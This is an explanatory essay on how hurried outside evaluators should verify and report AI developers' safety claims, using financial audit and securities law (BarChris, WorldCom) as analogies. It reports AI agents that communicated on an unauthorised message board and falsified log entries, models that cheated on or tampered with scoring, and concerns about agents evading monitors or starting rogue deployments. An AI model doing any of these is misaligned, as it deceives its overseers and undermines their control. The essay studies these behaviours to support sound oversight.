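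On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and thought. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, so no sample from them could show what the search had missed. The investigators described this limitation in an interim report. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simpler search for agents that had used the agents' message board. Excluding duplicates, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, as well as a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They discovered only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name.

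To test whether their collection of transcripts was complete, the evaluators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the collection probably contained a little over 90% of the activity itself. The test worked because the board was separate from the transcripts, but it couldn't detect agents that communicated only somewhere else. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the same software. METR found this consistent with what it knew, but did not investigate the estimate carefully.

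The investigators used a similar method for the timing of events. OpenAI said it didn't have time to reconstruct when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. This is a good use of a busy developer's help, because 20 verified examples were enough to test a method the team could apply to the rest.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence of redaction. But the agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, as small experiments. The investigators found no case of agents successfully altering logs afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. An honest developer can therefore unknowingly supply false records, and an attestation by its staff doesn't protect against that.

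METR reports other gaps. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems directly. The AI agents that helped them with the reading ran on one of the models from the attack, and the investigators couldn't be sure those agents were honest. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. This is a reason to be somewhat more cautious about the passages that rest on judgment than about the counts.

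### Responding to a warning sign

A warning sign is a fact that would make a careful reviewer doubt what the developer has said. Lawyers call it a red flag, and courts look closely at what a reviewer did after seeing one. Many warning signs have innocent explanations, but the reviewer can't rely on the statement until it has checked the explanation. If two pieces of evidence conflict, or if auditors doubt that information is reliable, the PCAOB requires them to resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. It doesn't expect them to be experts in detecting forgeries, but they must change their planned checks or do additional ones if something suggests that a document is not authentic.

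Suppose the team of four finds one wrong record in its sample of 40. According to the record, the monitor stopped an attempt within seconds, but the raw log shows that a staff member noticed it the next day. At that rate, the whole file would contain about ten errors, although the true number could plausibly be as high as 40.

The team should first check another 40 records and note whether any errors make the monitor look better or worse than it was. Careless mistakes should sometimes make it look worse. If the team finds three more errors and all four make the monitor look better, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation, since four errors that were equally likely to go either way would all favor the monitor only one time in sixteen. The team should also find out who wrote the incident records and whether the same person compiled the records of where the monitor was running, because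 its conclusion depends more on that second set.

If the wider check won't fit into the remaining days, the team should ask for more time. This developer has said the launch date can't move, but it said so before anybody found a false record, and it may prefer a short delay to an unfavourable report. If it refuses, the team can take the time from lower-priority checks.

The remaining option is to withdraw reliance, meaning the team stops using the statement and removes everything that depended on it from the conclusion. Losing the incident records would do little harm, since they only helped the team write realistic scenarios, and it can write others. If the team could no longer trust the records of where the monitor was running, it would have no basis for any conclusion about coverage. Evidence of deliberate deception would be worse still, because the developer also supplied the monitor,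 the agent and the logs. Four people can't rebuild all of that independently in a few days, so in that case they should stop the review and refuse to support the developer's claim.

### What can silence staff

Employees can often tell a reviewer in a minute what would take days to find in the logs, but only if they feel free to talk. Contracts can discourage them from talking even after they leave. Portfolio.hu's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company, from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses unless the obligation was mutual. OpenAI said it had never taken back shares from people who refused to sign and never would, but former employees who feared losing their shares might still have kept quiet.

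Current staff can lose their jobs. In October 2026, three OpenAI safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that the company had fired them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he had really been fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

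OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their open letter. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

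Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still share something without permission. But OpenAI hasn't explained what the three did wrong, so an employee who wants to help an evaluator has little way of knowing what is allowed. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC (2026). He is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI rejected his description. Even if OpenAI was justified, an evaluator there should now be less reassured when nobody mentions another incident.

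Before its interviews, the team of four can reduce the problem by asking the developer to tell staff in writing what they may discuss, and to promise that honest answers will not count against them. It can also choose some of the interviewees, so that it doesn't hear only from the two engineers the developer offered. In the interviews, it can ask which log or document contains the answer to a question, instead of asking for the answer. An employee risks less by pointing to a log than by accusing a colleague, and the team gets evidence it can check without naming the person who helped.

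## Reporting a check that was cut short

By the eighth day, the invented team of four has finished its tests and must decide what it can tell readers. Across the team's 20 scenarios, the agent tried 59 times to get around a restriction, and the monitor raised an alarm each time. The developer's records list 40 places where staff used the agent last month, but the team received the monitor's raw logs for only 37. It checked 59 random combinations of place and day from those 37 and found the monitor running in all of them. One of the three places without logs is the computing cluster where the company trains its models. The team also checked 80 of the 400 incident records and found only one error, the record that wrongly credited the monitor with stopping an attempt.

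### What the report should contain

A reader can't judge these results without knowing how the team got them. The last column of the table shows what the team could write.

| Item | What it tells the reader | The team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Whether the findings concern the system in use | The agent and monitor supplied on the first day; the monitor's digital fingerprint matched the copy the company was running |
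| Dates and hours | How much work the team did | Ten working days, with 26 person-days of investigation |
| Access | Which faults the team could have found | The agent, the monitor, incident records, interviews, and raw logs for 37 of 40 places |
| Statements taken on trust | What to discount if the reader doubts the developer | The list of 40 places is complete; the agent did not practise on similar scenarios |
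| Checks planned and not done | Where the team meant to look and couldn't | Logs for three places, requested twice |
| Checks left out from the start | What the team chose not to examine | Training the agent to evade the monitor, attempts lasting several days, and unrecorded uses |
| Redactions | Whether hidden material affects the conclusion | One system's name, with no effect on the conclusion |
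| Who reviewed the draft | Who could have softened it | The developer's security and legal staff, who asked for no change to the findings |
| When the conclusion lapses | How long the reader can rely on it | When the developer changes the monitor, the agent or the tools the agent can use |

The team should also disclose any help it had from AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that staff used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure that was testing it. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk for that model, but warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Outside evaluators who have only ten days face the same temptation.

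Published test results usually lack much of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI test results and examines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on the paper's list. Readers could rarely compare sources, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

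These figures describe benchmark scores, and safety reviews may be better documented. The 10.7% also depends on how ambitious the list is. To encourage adoption, Reuel and colleagues let people leave parts of the record blank. That is sensible for a large public database. In a hurried review, though, a blank could mean that the evaluators found nothing, didn't look, or weren't allowed to say. If they didn't look, they should write "not done".

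### How auditors report a missing check

Financial auditors have dealt with late appointments for much longer. Companies usually count their warehouse stock at the end of the financial year, so an auditor hired in February can't attend a count held on 31 December. Under ISA 501, an international auditing standard used in many countries, the auditor must attend the count if the stock is material, meaning large enough to influence readers of the accounts. The auditor is excused only if attending is impracticable, not merely inconvenient.

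An auditor who missed the year-end stock count has to look for other evidence. One method is to count the stock later and work backwards. Suppose the auditor finds 900 machines in the warehouse on 10 February, and the company has received 300 and shipped 400 since the year-end. It must then have had 900 − 300 + 400 = 1,000 machines on 31 December. This figure is only as accurate as the records of deliveries and shipments, so the auditor tests those too. The auditor can also look for documents showing that the company later sold particular items it claimed to have had at the year-end.

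AI evaluators can sometimes work backwards in the same way. The team of four could test today's monitor and then examine every change the developer has made to it since last month. But the team can't determine whether the monitor was switched on in the training cluster, because the only evidence is in logs it doesn't have.

If no other evidence is sufficient, ISA 501 requires the auditor to follow ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions. The auditor then has to judge how wrong the accounts could be because of what wasn't checked. If the possible error is material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of what wasn't checked. If the possible error is material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has no opinion. An error is pervasive if it would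 affect many parts of the accounts or a very large part of them, or if readers couldn't understand the accounts without the missing information.

Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and its auditor can't verify the stock. If the stock is worth $100,000, the gap probably won't affect the opinion. If it's worth $15 million, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion, and if it's worth $80 million, the auditor would probably disclaim one. ISA 705 sets no such percentages, so two careful auditors could draw the lines in different places. But both would have to consider the error that might exist, and neither could dismiss the gap just because the company seemed honest. In one of the standard's model reports, an auditor appointed after the year-end missed the stock counts and also couldn't confirm what customers owed, and the two gaps together lead to a disclaimer.

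Auditors also have to make the limitation hard to miss. The opinion carries a heading such as "Qualified Opinion", and under the standard, "subject to" is too weak a phrase to introduce the exception. If the company's managers caused the gap by refusing access, the auditor must ask them to reconsider and, if they won't, tell the directors who oversee them. If the possible effects of the gap are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

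By this reasoning, the team should give no conclusion about coverage. Logs are missing for only 3 of the 40 places, but that gap is too serious for an "except for", because the claim was that the monitor ran in every place, and an unmonitored agent in the training cluster could tamper with the company's next model. Even for the other 37 places, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the monitor was probably off in less than about 5% of cases.

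Before a merger, a company's directors often pay an investment bank for a fairness opinion, an assessment of whether the price is fair from a financial point of view. Much of the bank's information comes from the company. Under Rule 5150 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, a bank that knows its opinion will reach public shareholders must disclose whether it independently verified the company's information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion and, if so, describe what it verified. The bank must also disclose whether its fee depends on the merger going through.

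The rule would be easy to copy for AI, and METR already meets the main requirement when it says which of OpenAI's assurances it didn't verify. But a bank can comply by saying it verified nothing, and shareholders who read the same sentence in every fairness opinion learn little about the deal. A list of unverified statements is more useful if the evaluator identifies which ones the conclusion depends on.

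### How AI evaluators have worded their limits

AI evaluators have no standard like ISA 705 for when to qualify or withhold a conclusion, so they have devised their own wording. In 2024, METR reported that OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview had not exceeded the best public model it had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". This wording suits a short test of what a model can do, because the evaluators have seen the model reach a certain level but don't know how much further it could go.

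METR's 15-day review of o3 and o4-mini is the best-known short review. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) summarises METR's findings and makes clear that the summary is its own. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It noticed no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but such hiding "wouldn't necessarily be detectable" in the outputs it could see. Readers need that caveat because they might otherwise think METR had ruled out hidden abilities.

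OpenAI's summary also shows how an average can hide a serious finding. Overall, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, but on one task it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

Someone who read only the opening of the same section would probably assume that METR had tested the models OpenAI released. OpenAI says there that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final launch candidates "to conduct their assessments". A few paragraphs later, it says that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Both statements can be true if METR received the final models but ran its tests on the earlier ones.

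Apollo Research's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest any of these evaluators has come to an auditor's disclaimer. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because its tests were inconclusive. The published summary, which Apollo co-wrote, mentions that Apollo found no egregious misalignment. Readers could take that as a pass if the summary didn't end by saying that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

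UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model and still gave findings. It reported no sabotage of safety research "on our task suite", but warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident of not being caught. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model, which partly addresses the concern that the released model might behave differently from the snapshot.

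Apollo and UK AISI seem to disagree about how often remarks about being tested appeared in Opus 4.6's output. Apollo saw high levels of them, whereas UK AISI counted them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Different checkpoints and scenarios could explain this, so readers need to know which ones each organisation used before treating either result as a fact about the model. UK AISI also found that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at telling tests from real use when asked, so the fall in remarks is not reassuring by itself.

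METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 report, METR cautioned that the model cheated so often that the result depended on how the cheating was scored.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
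| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle estimate ranges from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Publishing only the first would have followed its normal method, but readers could have mistaken that estimate for a reliable result, so METR helped them by publishing all three.

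METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's figures and only weakly on METR's own test. METR also says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because that might mean they had learned to evade detection.

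METR also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR put the approval requirement at the top of the post and the right to block in a footnote. An auditor following ISA 705 would have to place a limitation as important as the right to block more prominently.

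The evaluation reused questions from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR says that for that report it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. A retelling could easily drop "plausibly" and "minimal", which would make the finding much more alarming. METR also calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk so far. Even if that is true, readers can't tell from a comparison with earlier work how much METR took on trust.

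### Whether readers notice

Disclosure helps only people who see it, understand it and change their minds because of it. Retellings of METR's and Apollo's reports give some evidence of whether that happens.

Journalists mostly kept METR's main caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World gave all three estimates and quoted METR's verdict on them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the caveat in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating, then reported that METR considered the performance figures barely usable.

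Press coverage was less careful with smaller qualifications. METR had said that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with one particular set of agent tools, and that prompts and task instructions can influence the rate. The Decoder reported this as the highest rate ever recorded among all publicly tested models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quoted the warning that none of the numbers was robust, but only after using the 11.3-hour figure to rank the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, a ranking that readers may remember better than the warning.

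The main caveat probably survived because the three wildly different numbers were newsworthy and METR put the warning in the same paragraph as the numbers. Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6 had neither advantage. It appears on page 119 of a system card of more than 200 pages, and Anthropic does not mention it in the abstract, where the company says safety evaluations showed a well-aligned model.

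Anthropic later argued in its sabotage risk report that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, and it listed "external testing" among the assessment's sources (quoted in METR, 2026). The sentence is accurate, and UK AISI's work partly supports it. But someone who read only that sentence would not learn that one outside evaluator had asked people to draw no conclusion from its tests.

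Even people who read the passages on outside testing got parts of them wrong. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a detailed commentary, emphasised that UK AISI had only an early snapshot for three days, but claimed that UK AISI found Opus 4.6 much less likely than Opus 4.5 to sabotage safety research. UK AISI had found it much less likely to *refuse* such research, with refusals falling from 60% of interactions to 26%. The commentary also said Apollo was not given enough time, which leaves out Apollo's own decision and its request that nobody treat the tests as evidence.

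*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* complained that Anthropic had buried Apollo's failure to get results, which should have been a "flashing alarm". The criticism is fair as to where the passage appears. But the failure is a reason to question whether current tests still work, and it isn't evidence either way about whether this model is dangerous.

A few articles and blog posts can't show how most readers respond, and their writers were unusually interested in evaluations. The readers who matter most are customers and officials deciding whether to rely on a model. Researchers could give some of them a report with the limitation in its first sentence and others the same report with the limitation near the end, then ask both groups whether they would approve the model. Until then, evaluators would be wise to assume that readers will see little beyond the main conclusion, and to state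 the most important limitation in the same sentence as that conclusion.

Even a prominent caveat has limits. If the evaluators say they didn't see the training cluster's logs, a customer knows to be cautious but can't find out what the logs contain. And if a sentence of disclosure is enough to excuse any gap, the developer has little reason to give the evaluators time to close it.

### Two conclusions from the same ten days

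Each column of this table, read from top to bottom, forms a conclusion. The developer would like to announce the first, and the team's work supports the second.

| Overclaims | Supported by the work | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts examined the monitor for ten days. | Four evaluators spent 26 person-days investigating the agent and monitor supplied on the first day. | States the amount of work and the version |
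| It caught 100% of the agent's attempts to get around security restrictions, beating the 95% target. | It caught all 59 attempts in our 20 scenarios. This fits the 95% claim, but the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. | Limits the result to the tests and gives the uncertainty |
| The developer's incident records support this result. | In ordinary use, it missed at least one attempt that the developer's records said it had caught. | Includes the unfavourable finding |
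| We found no gaps in coverage. | We draw no conclusion about whether it covered all internal use, because we received no logs for three places, including the training cluster. | Distinguishes finding nothing from not being able to look |
| The agent is safe to use inside the company. | We did not train the agent to evade the monitor or look for unrecorded uses. Our findings lapse if the developer changes the monitor, the agent or its tools. | Answers only the questions the team tested |

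The 14% comes from counting the 20 scenarios, rather than the 59 attempts, as independent tests. It is approximately the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)²⁰ falls to 5%. Counting all 59 attempts would give a limit of about 5%. The team can't tell which limit is closer to the truth, so it reports the less favorable one.

"We found no gaps in coverage" is the most misleading sentence in the first column, because the developer could defend it as literally true, yet most readers would take it to mean that the team had looked everywhere.

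The developer asks to announce that outside experts saw the monitor catch every attempt. It agreed at the start that the team must approve the wording. The team approves a version that says the monitor caught all 59 test attempts but the evaluators could not establish whether it covers all internal use. Both facts are in one sentence so that the first is hard to quote without the second.

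## How courts have judged reviewers who relied on the company's word

If the monitor later fails, a customer may ask whether the team of four should have checked more. Courts have been answering that question about other hurried reviewers for decades, and the law is most developed for people who help companies sell shares and bonds in the United States. To sell these securities to the public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC. The statement includes the prospectus, the document that investors read. Investment banks called underwriters typically investigate the company, relying heavily on what its managers tell them, and then buy the securities and resell them.

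Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact or misled them by leaving one out. Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls it investors' primary remedy for such errors. They can sue the company, its directors, anyone else who signed the document, the underwriters, and the auditor who certified the accounts. They don't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or that they relied on the false statement.

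The company can't escape liability by showing that it was careful, but the other defendants can. Lawyers call this the due diligence defence, although the federal judge Cote (2004) points out in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* that the phrase isn't in the Securities Act. Congress wanted underwriters to investigate carefully, but it rejected the idea that they should insure investors against every error.

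### What a defendant has to prove

| Part of the registration statement | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|
| A part for which no expert vouches | The defendant made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds afterwards to believe that the part was true and complete, and did believe it |
| A part for which another person vouches as an expert, such as audited accounts | The defendant did not believe that the part was untrue or incomplete, and had no reasonable ground to believe so |
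| A part for which the defendant vouches as an expert | The defendant made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds afterwards to believe that the part was true and complete, and did believe it |

An underwriter can therefore rely on audited accounts without repeating the audit, as long as it has no reason to doubt them. For everything else, it needs a reasonable investigation as well as an honest belief. The Act defines "reasonable" as what a prudent man would do in managing his own property. The defendant has the burden of proof, so an underwriter that kept no record of its checks would struggle to prove it made them. Courts also judge the defendant's belief as of the day the registration statement took effect, so a check made in March may not support a statement that took effect in May.

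### The bowling-alley company

For 35 years, no court defined how thoroughly underwriters must investigate. Judge McLean was the first to do so, in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys during a craze for the sport, and its reported sales grew from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960. Customers paid a small deposit and signed notes promising to pay the rest over several years. BarChris sold many of these notes to a finance company, Talcott, which could make BarChris buy them back if a customer fell behind. BarChris was always short of cash. In May 1961 it raised more than $3 million by selling debentures, a type of bond, and 17 months later it filed for bankruptcy.

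Eight underwriters, led by Drexel, handled the sale. The Drexel partner in charge, Coleman, read about the industry, asked BarChris's banks and Talcott about the company, and attended three long meetings on the prospectus in March. He and the underwriters' lawyer, Ballard, asked sensible questions but accepted answers they could have checked against documents.

| What BarChris told them | The position when the sale began | Where they could have looked |
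|---|---|---|
| The figure for unfilled orders would be firm | The prospectus claimed $6.9 million, but the true figure was $2.4 million | Contracts with customers |
| There was no real chance of having to take alleys back from customers | BarChris might have had to buy back over $1.35 million of notes from four customers | Talcott's letters and BarChris's own record of late payers |
| The officers had no outstanding loans to the company and planned none | BarChris owed its officers $386,615 | The company's books |
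| BarChris was liable for only 25% of the sums due under certain leases | It was liable for 100% | The financing agreements with Talcott |
| BarChris did not operate alleys itself | It was running one and about to run two more | Minutes of its subsidiaries, for the two new alleys |

Ballard sent a junior colleague to BarChris's offices for one day to read the minutes and the major contracts. The only contract the colleague could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. He noticed that some executive committee minutes were missing. BarChris's treasurer, Kircher, said those meetings had been routine, and Ballard didn't insist on a written record. Ballard would have learned from Kircher's notes of a long discussion about customers who weren't paying, and of a report that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

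McLean accepted that the underwriters believed the prospectus, but he ruled against them because their lawyers had made almost no attempt to verify what the company's managers said. He reasoned that if underwriters could take managers at their word, making underwriters liable would give investors no additional protection. The seven underwriters other than Drexel, who had relied entirely on Drexel and the lawyers, also lost.

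The underwriters had argued that they should be allowed to trust the company's officers, just as a company director may. McLean replied that underwriters don't appoint those officers, who may exaggerate or lie to get the company's securities sold. He refused to set a fixed rule for how much an underwriter must verify. He said that Grant, the company's lawyer and also a director, could not reasonably be required to conduct an audit but could reasonably be required to check things that were easy to verify. The underwriters' defense did succeed for the audited 1960 accounts, which also contained material errors, because they had no reason to distrust the auditor.

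Two outside directors, Auslander and Rose, joined the board on 17 April 1961, a month before the sale. Auslander, a bank chairman, had made general inquiries about BarChris before joining, much like a credit check. Two executives told him that everything in the final document was correct, and he signed a separate signature page without seeing the document itself. Rose spent about ten minutes reading an early version.

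McLean acknowledged that Auslander had little chance to learn about the company, but held that a director is liable "no matter how new he is". Otherwise, new directors would escape responsibility. Both men therefore lost, except on the audited accounts. The ruling doesn't establish how much a newcomer must do in a month, because neither man had checked the prospectus at all. A director who had spent that month reading the main contracts and the missing minutes would have had a much stronger defence.

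The auditor, Peat, Marwick, also failed to prove its defence, and its case shows that a good plan can become evidence against a reviewer who doesn't follow it. Its employee Berardi spent 20½ hours reviewing what had changed since the audited accounts. He asked BarChris's controller about the shortage of cash and accepted the answer that it was "some temporary difficulty". He didn't know that the company had an executive committee. McLean said he wasn't holding accountants to a higher standard than their own profession's. Peat, Marwick's written plan for the review met that standard, but Berardi had skipped some of its steps, spent too little time and accepted glib answers.

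McLean did not blame Berardi for every error. BarChris had increased its bank balance at the end of 1960 with $145,000 that it had to return in January. Berardi confirmed the balance with the bank, and nothing he saw suggested that the money came with conditions. McLean thought it unreasonable to expect him to read all the company's correspondence when he had no reason to be suspicious.

### Selling securities within hours

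In the early 1980s the SEC let large, widely followed companies sell securities much more quickly. They could refer readers to reports they had already filed instead of writing a long new document, and through shelf registration they could register securities once and sell them whenever they liked over the next two years. In a 1984 economic analysis quoted by Cote, the legal scholar Merritt Fox describes how a company could contact several underwriters, choose the one with the best terms, and offer the securities "in a matter of hours". Before these changes, underwriters had weeks to investigate.

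Underwriters told the SEC that competition would make a proper investigation impossible, because a company in a hurry could choose a rival willing to do less. They also doubted that they could afford to investigate before knowing whether a company would hire them. Suppose five banks are equally likely to win a sale and a proper investigation costs $200,000. A bank that always investigates in advance will spend an average of $1 million per sale it wins, while one that waits until the company has chosen it will spend only $200,000 but may have just a few hours to do the work. Preparing early costs less if the bank can use the same knowledge for several sales by one company.

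The SEC replied with Rule 176, which it proposed in 1981 and adopted in 1982. The rule lists circumstances that help determine whether an investigation was reasonable, including the type of company and security, the defendant's role, and the information available. It also considers whether it was reasonable to rely on employees whose jobs should have given them the facts, and whether the defendant had any responsibility for an earlier report when the company filed it. Shortage of time is not on the list, and the rule gives underwriters no automatic protection for errors in those earlier reports.

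The SEC accepted that underwriters would need different methods, but said these must be "equally thorough". It advised underwriters to study likely clients continuously, read their filings as they appeared, and attend the meetings where companies drafted their reports. A company could also choose one law firm in advance to act for whichever underwriters it later hired. The SEC reminded underwriters that nobody could force them to proceed before they had finished investigating. In 1998 it noted that it had expressly rejected considering competitive timing and pressure when judging whether an investigation was reasonable.

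Many lawyers and academics thought this unrealistic. According to Cote, a committee of the American Bar Association told the SEC in 2001 that underwriters could not meet the standard in the current market. The law professor Donald Langevoort saw a strong practical case for excusing underwriters from any duty to inquire unless they had been reckless. He argued that holding them liable for ordinary carelessness was harder to justify now that they had a smaller part in each sale. Cote took such calls for reform as a sign that the existing law still required an investigation.

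### The warning signs at WorldCom

WorldCom, a telecommunications company, sold about $5 billion of bonds in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001, which was then the largest public debt offering in American history. Its biggest expense was line costs, mainly what it paid to use other companies' networks. In April 2001, its managers secretly removed $771 million of these costs from the first quarter's expenses and recorded them as investments, which made the business look more profitable. The company announced in June 2002 that its accounts were wrong and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

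The underwriters' written record for the 2001 sale covers almost four weeks, from 19 April to 16 May. In that time, they sent WorldCom a list of questions, spoke to its finance chief by telephone, held one call with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and read minutes, filings and press releases. The finance chief told them there was nothing else material to disclose. The investors argued that these inquiries were cursory and that the underwriters had accepted almost formulaic answers. Lack of time seems a poor excuse, because the underwriters could have made more than a few telephone calls in four weeks.

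The investors said that three facts should have made the underwriters doubt even the audited accounts:

- **Line costs.** WorldCom reported much lower line costs, as a share of revenue, than its two closest competitors. Cote held that a jury could find this suspicious enough to require further investigation, even though the figures were public and audited.
- **Asset values.** Competitors had reduced the stated value of their networks, but WorldCom had not, although its long-distance business was deteriorating. Cote left this to the jury too.
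- **The chief executive's debts.** Bernard Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares and would suffer badly if their price fell. Cote ruled that this was not a warning sign about the accounts, because a motive and an opportunity for fraud gave the underwriters no reason to think that he would commit it.

The underwriters asked Judge Cote to rule that they had to doubt an audit only if they had "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem. She refused, because any information that would make a prudent person doubt the accounts can be a warning sign. An ordinary event at one company may be alarming at another, so she would not exempt any category of information.

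The banks had their own doubts about WorldCom. Several had lowered their internal credit ratings for it in February 2001, and J.P. Morgan, one of the two lead underwriters, bought protection against a WorldCom default. But WorldCom had told banks that they could help sell the bonds only if they also helped refinance its credit line, and it offered larger roles to those that committed more money. The investors argued that a bank worried enough to protect itself should have investigated more thoroughly before selling the bonds to others.

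### Comfort letters

The first-quarter figures for 2001 were unaudited. Andersen gave the underwriters comfort letters, in which an auditor reports that nothing found in a limited review suggests the figures are wrong. The underwriters argued that such a letter should be enough unless there was a warning sign about the accounts. Cote disagreed, ruling that the figures didn't qualify for the lighter duty that applies to an expert's work, because an auditor doesn't test the records in a limited review as it would in an audit. She treated a comfort letter as important evidence of a reasonable investigation, but not as a substitute for one.

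Andersen's 2001 letter was also weaker than its 2000 letter. In 2000, Andersen had written that it knew of no important change the figures needed to comply with accepted accounting principles. In 2001, it wrote only that nothing suggested WorldCom had prepared its figures on a substantially different basis from earlier accounts. A banker at J.P. Morgan and one of the underwriters' lawyers noticed the difference. A banker at Salomon Smith Barney, the other lead underwriter, thought it important to understand why the wording had changed, but advised colleagues not to get "too vocal" because WorldCom was "a bear to deal with on that subject".

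The underwriters warned that if comfort letters weren't enough, they would have to hire their own accountants to repeat the auditor's work, which would make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Cote answered that underwriters had many options between collecting a letter and auditing the company again.

### Whether lack of time or a hidden fraud is an excuse

The underwriters said that shelf registration and Rule 176 had shifted the emphasis towards continuous learning about an industry and reliance on other professionals. Cote held that the methods and timing of investigations had changed, but that the test was still whether an investigation was reasonable in the circumstances. She did not rule on the underwriters' arguments about how difficult it was to meet the traditional standard in a fast sale, because they had not asked her to decide whether their long acquaintance with WorldCom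 amounted to a reasonable investigation. They said they could prove at trial that it did.

The underwriters also argued that investigating would have been pointless because WorldCom's managers had hidden the fraud from everybody, including Andersen. Some evidence supported this. WorldCom's internal auditors finished an audit of capital spending around January 2002 without finding the fraud. That May, they asked about an unfamiliar accounting term, "prepaid capacity", and one of them then traced the false entries within hours. But he had access to the company's books, which the underwriters might never have obtained. However, an internal report from April 2001 put the quarter's capital spending $544 million below the figure WorldCom announced six days later. An underwriter could at least have asked for such a report.

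Cote didn't have to decide whether a better investigation would have exposed the fraud, because an underwriter's defence depends on whether it investigated reasonably. A reasonable investigation is a defence even if it misses a fraud, but an underwriter can't excuse a poor one by arguing that a better one would have found nothing.

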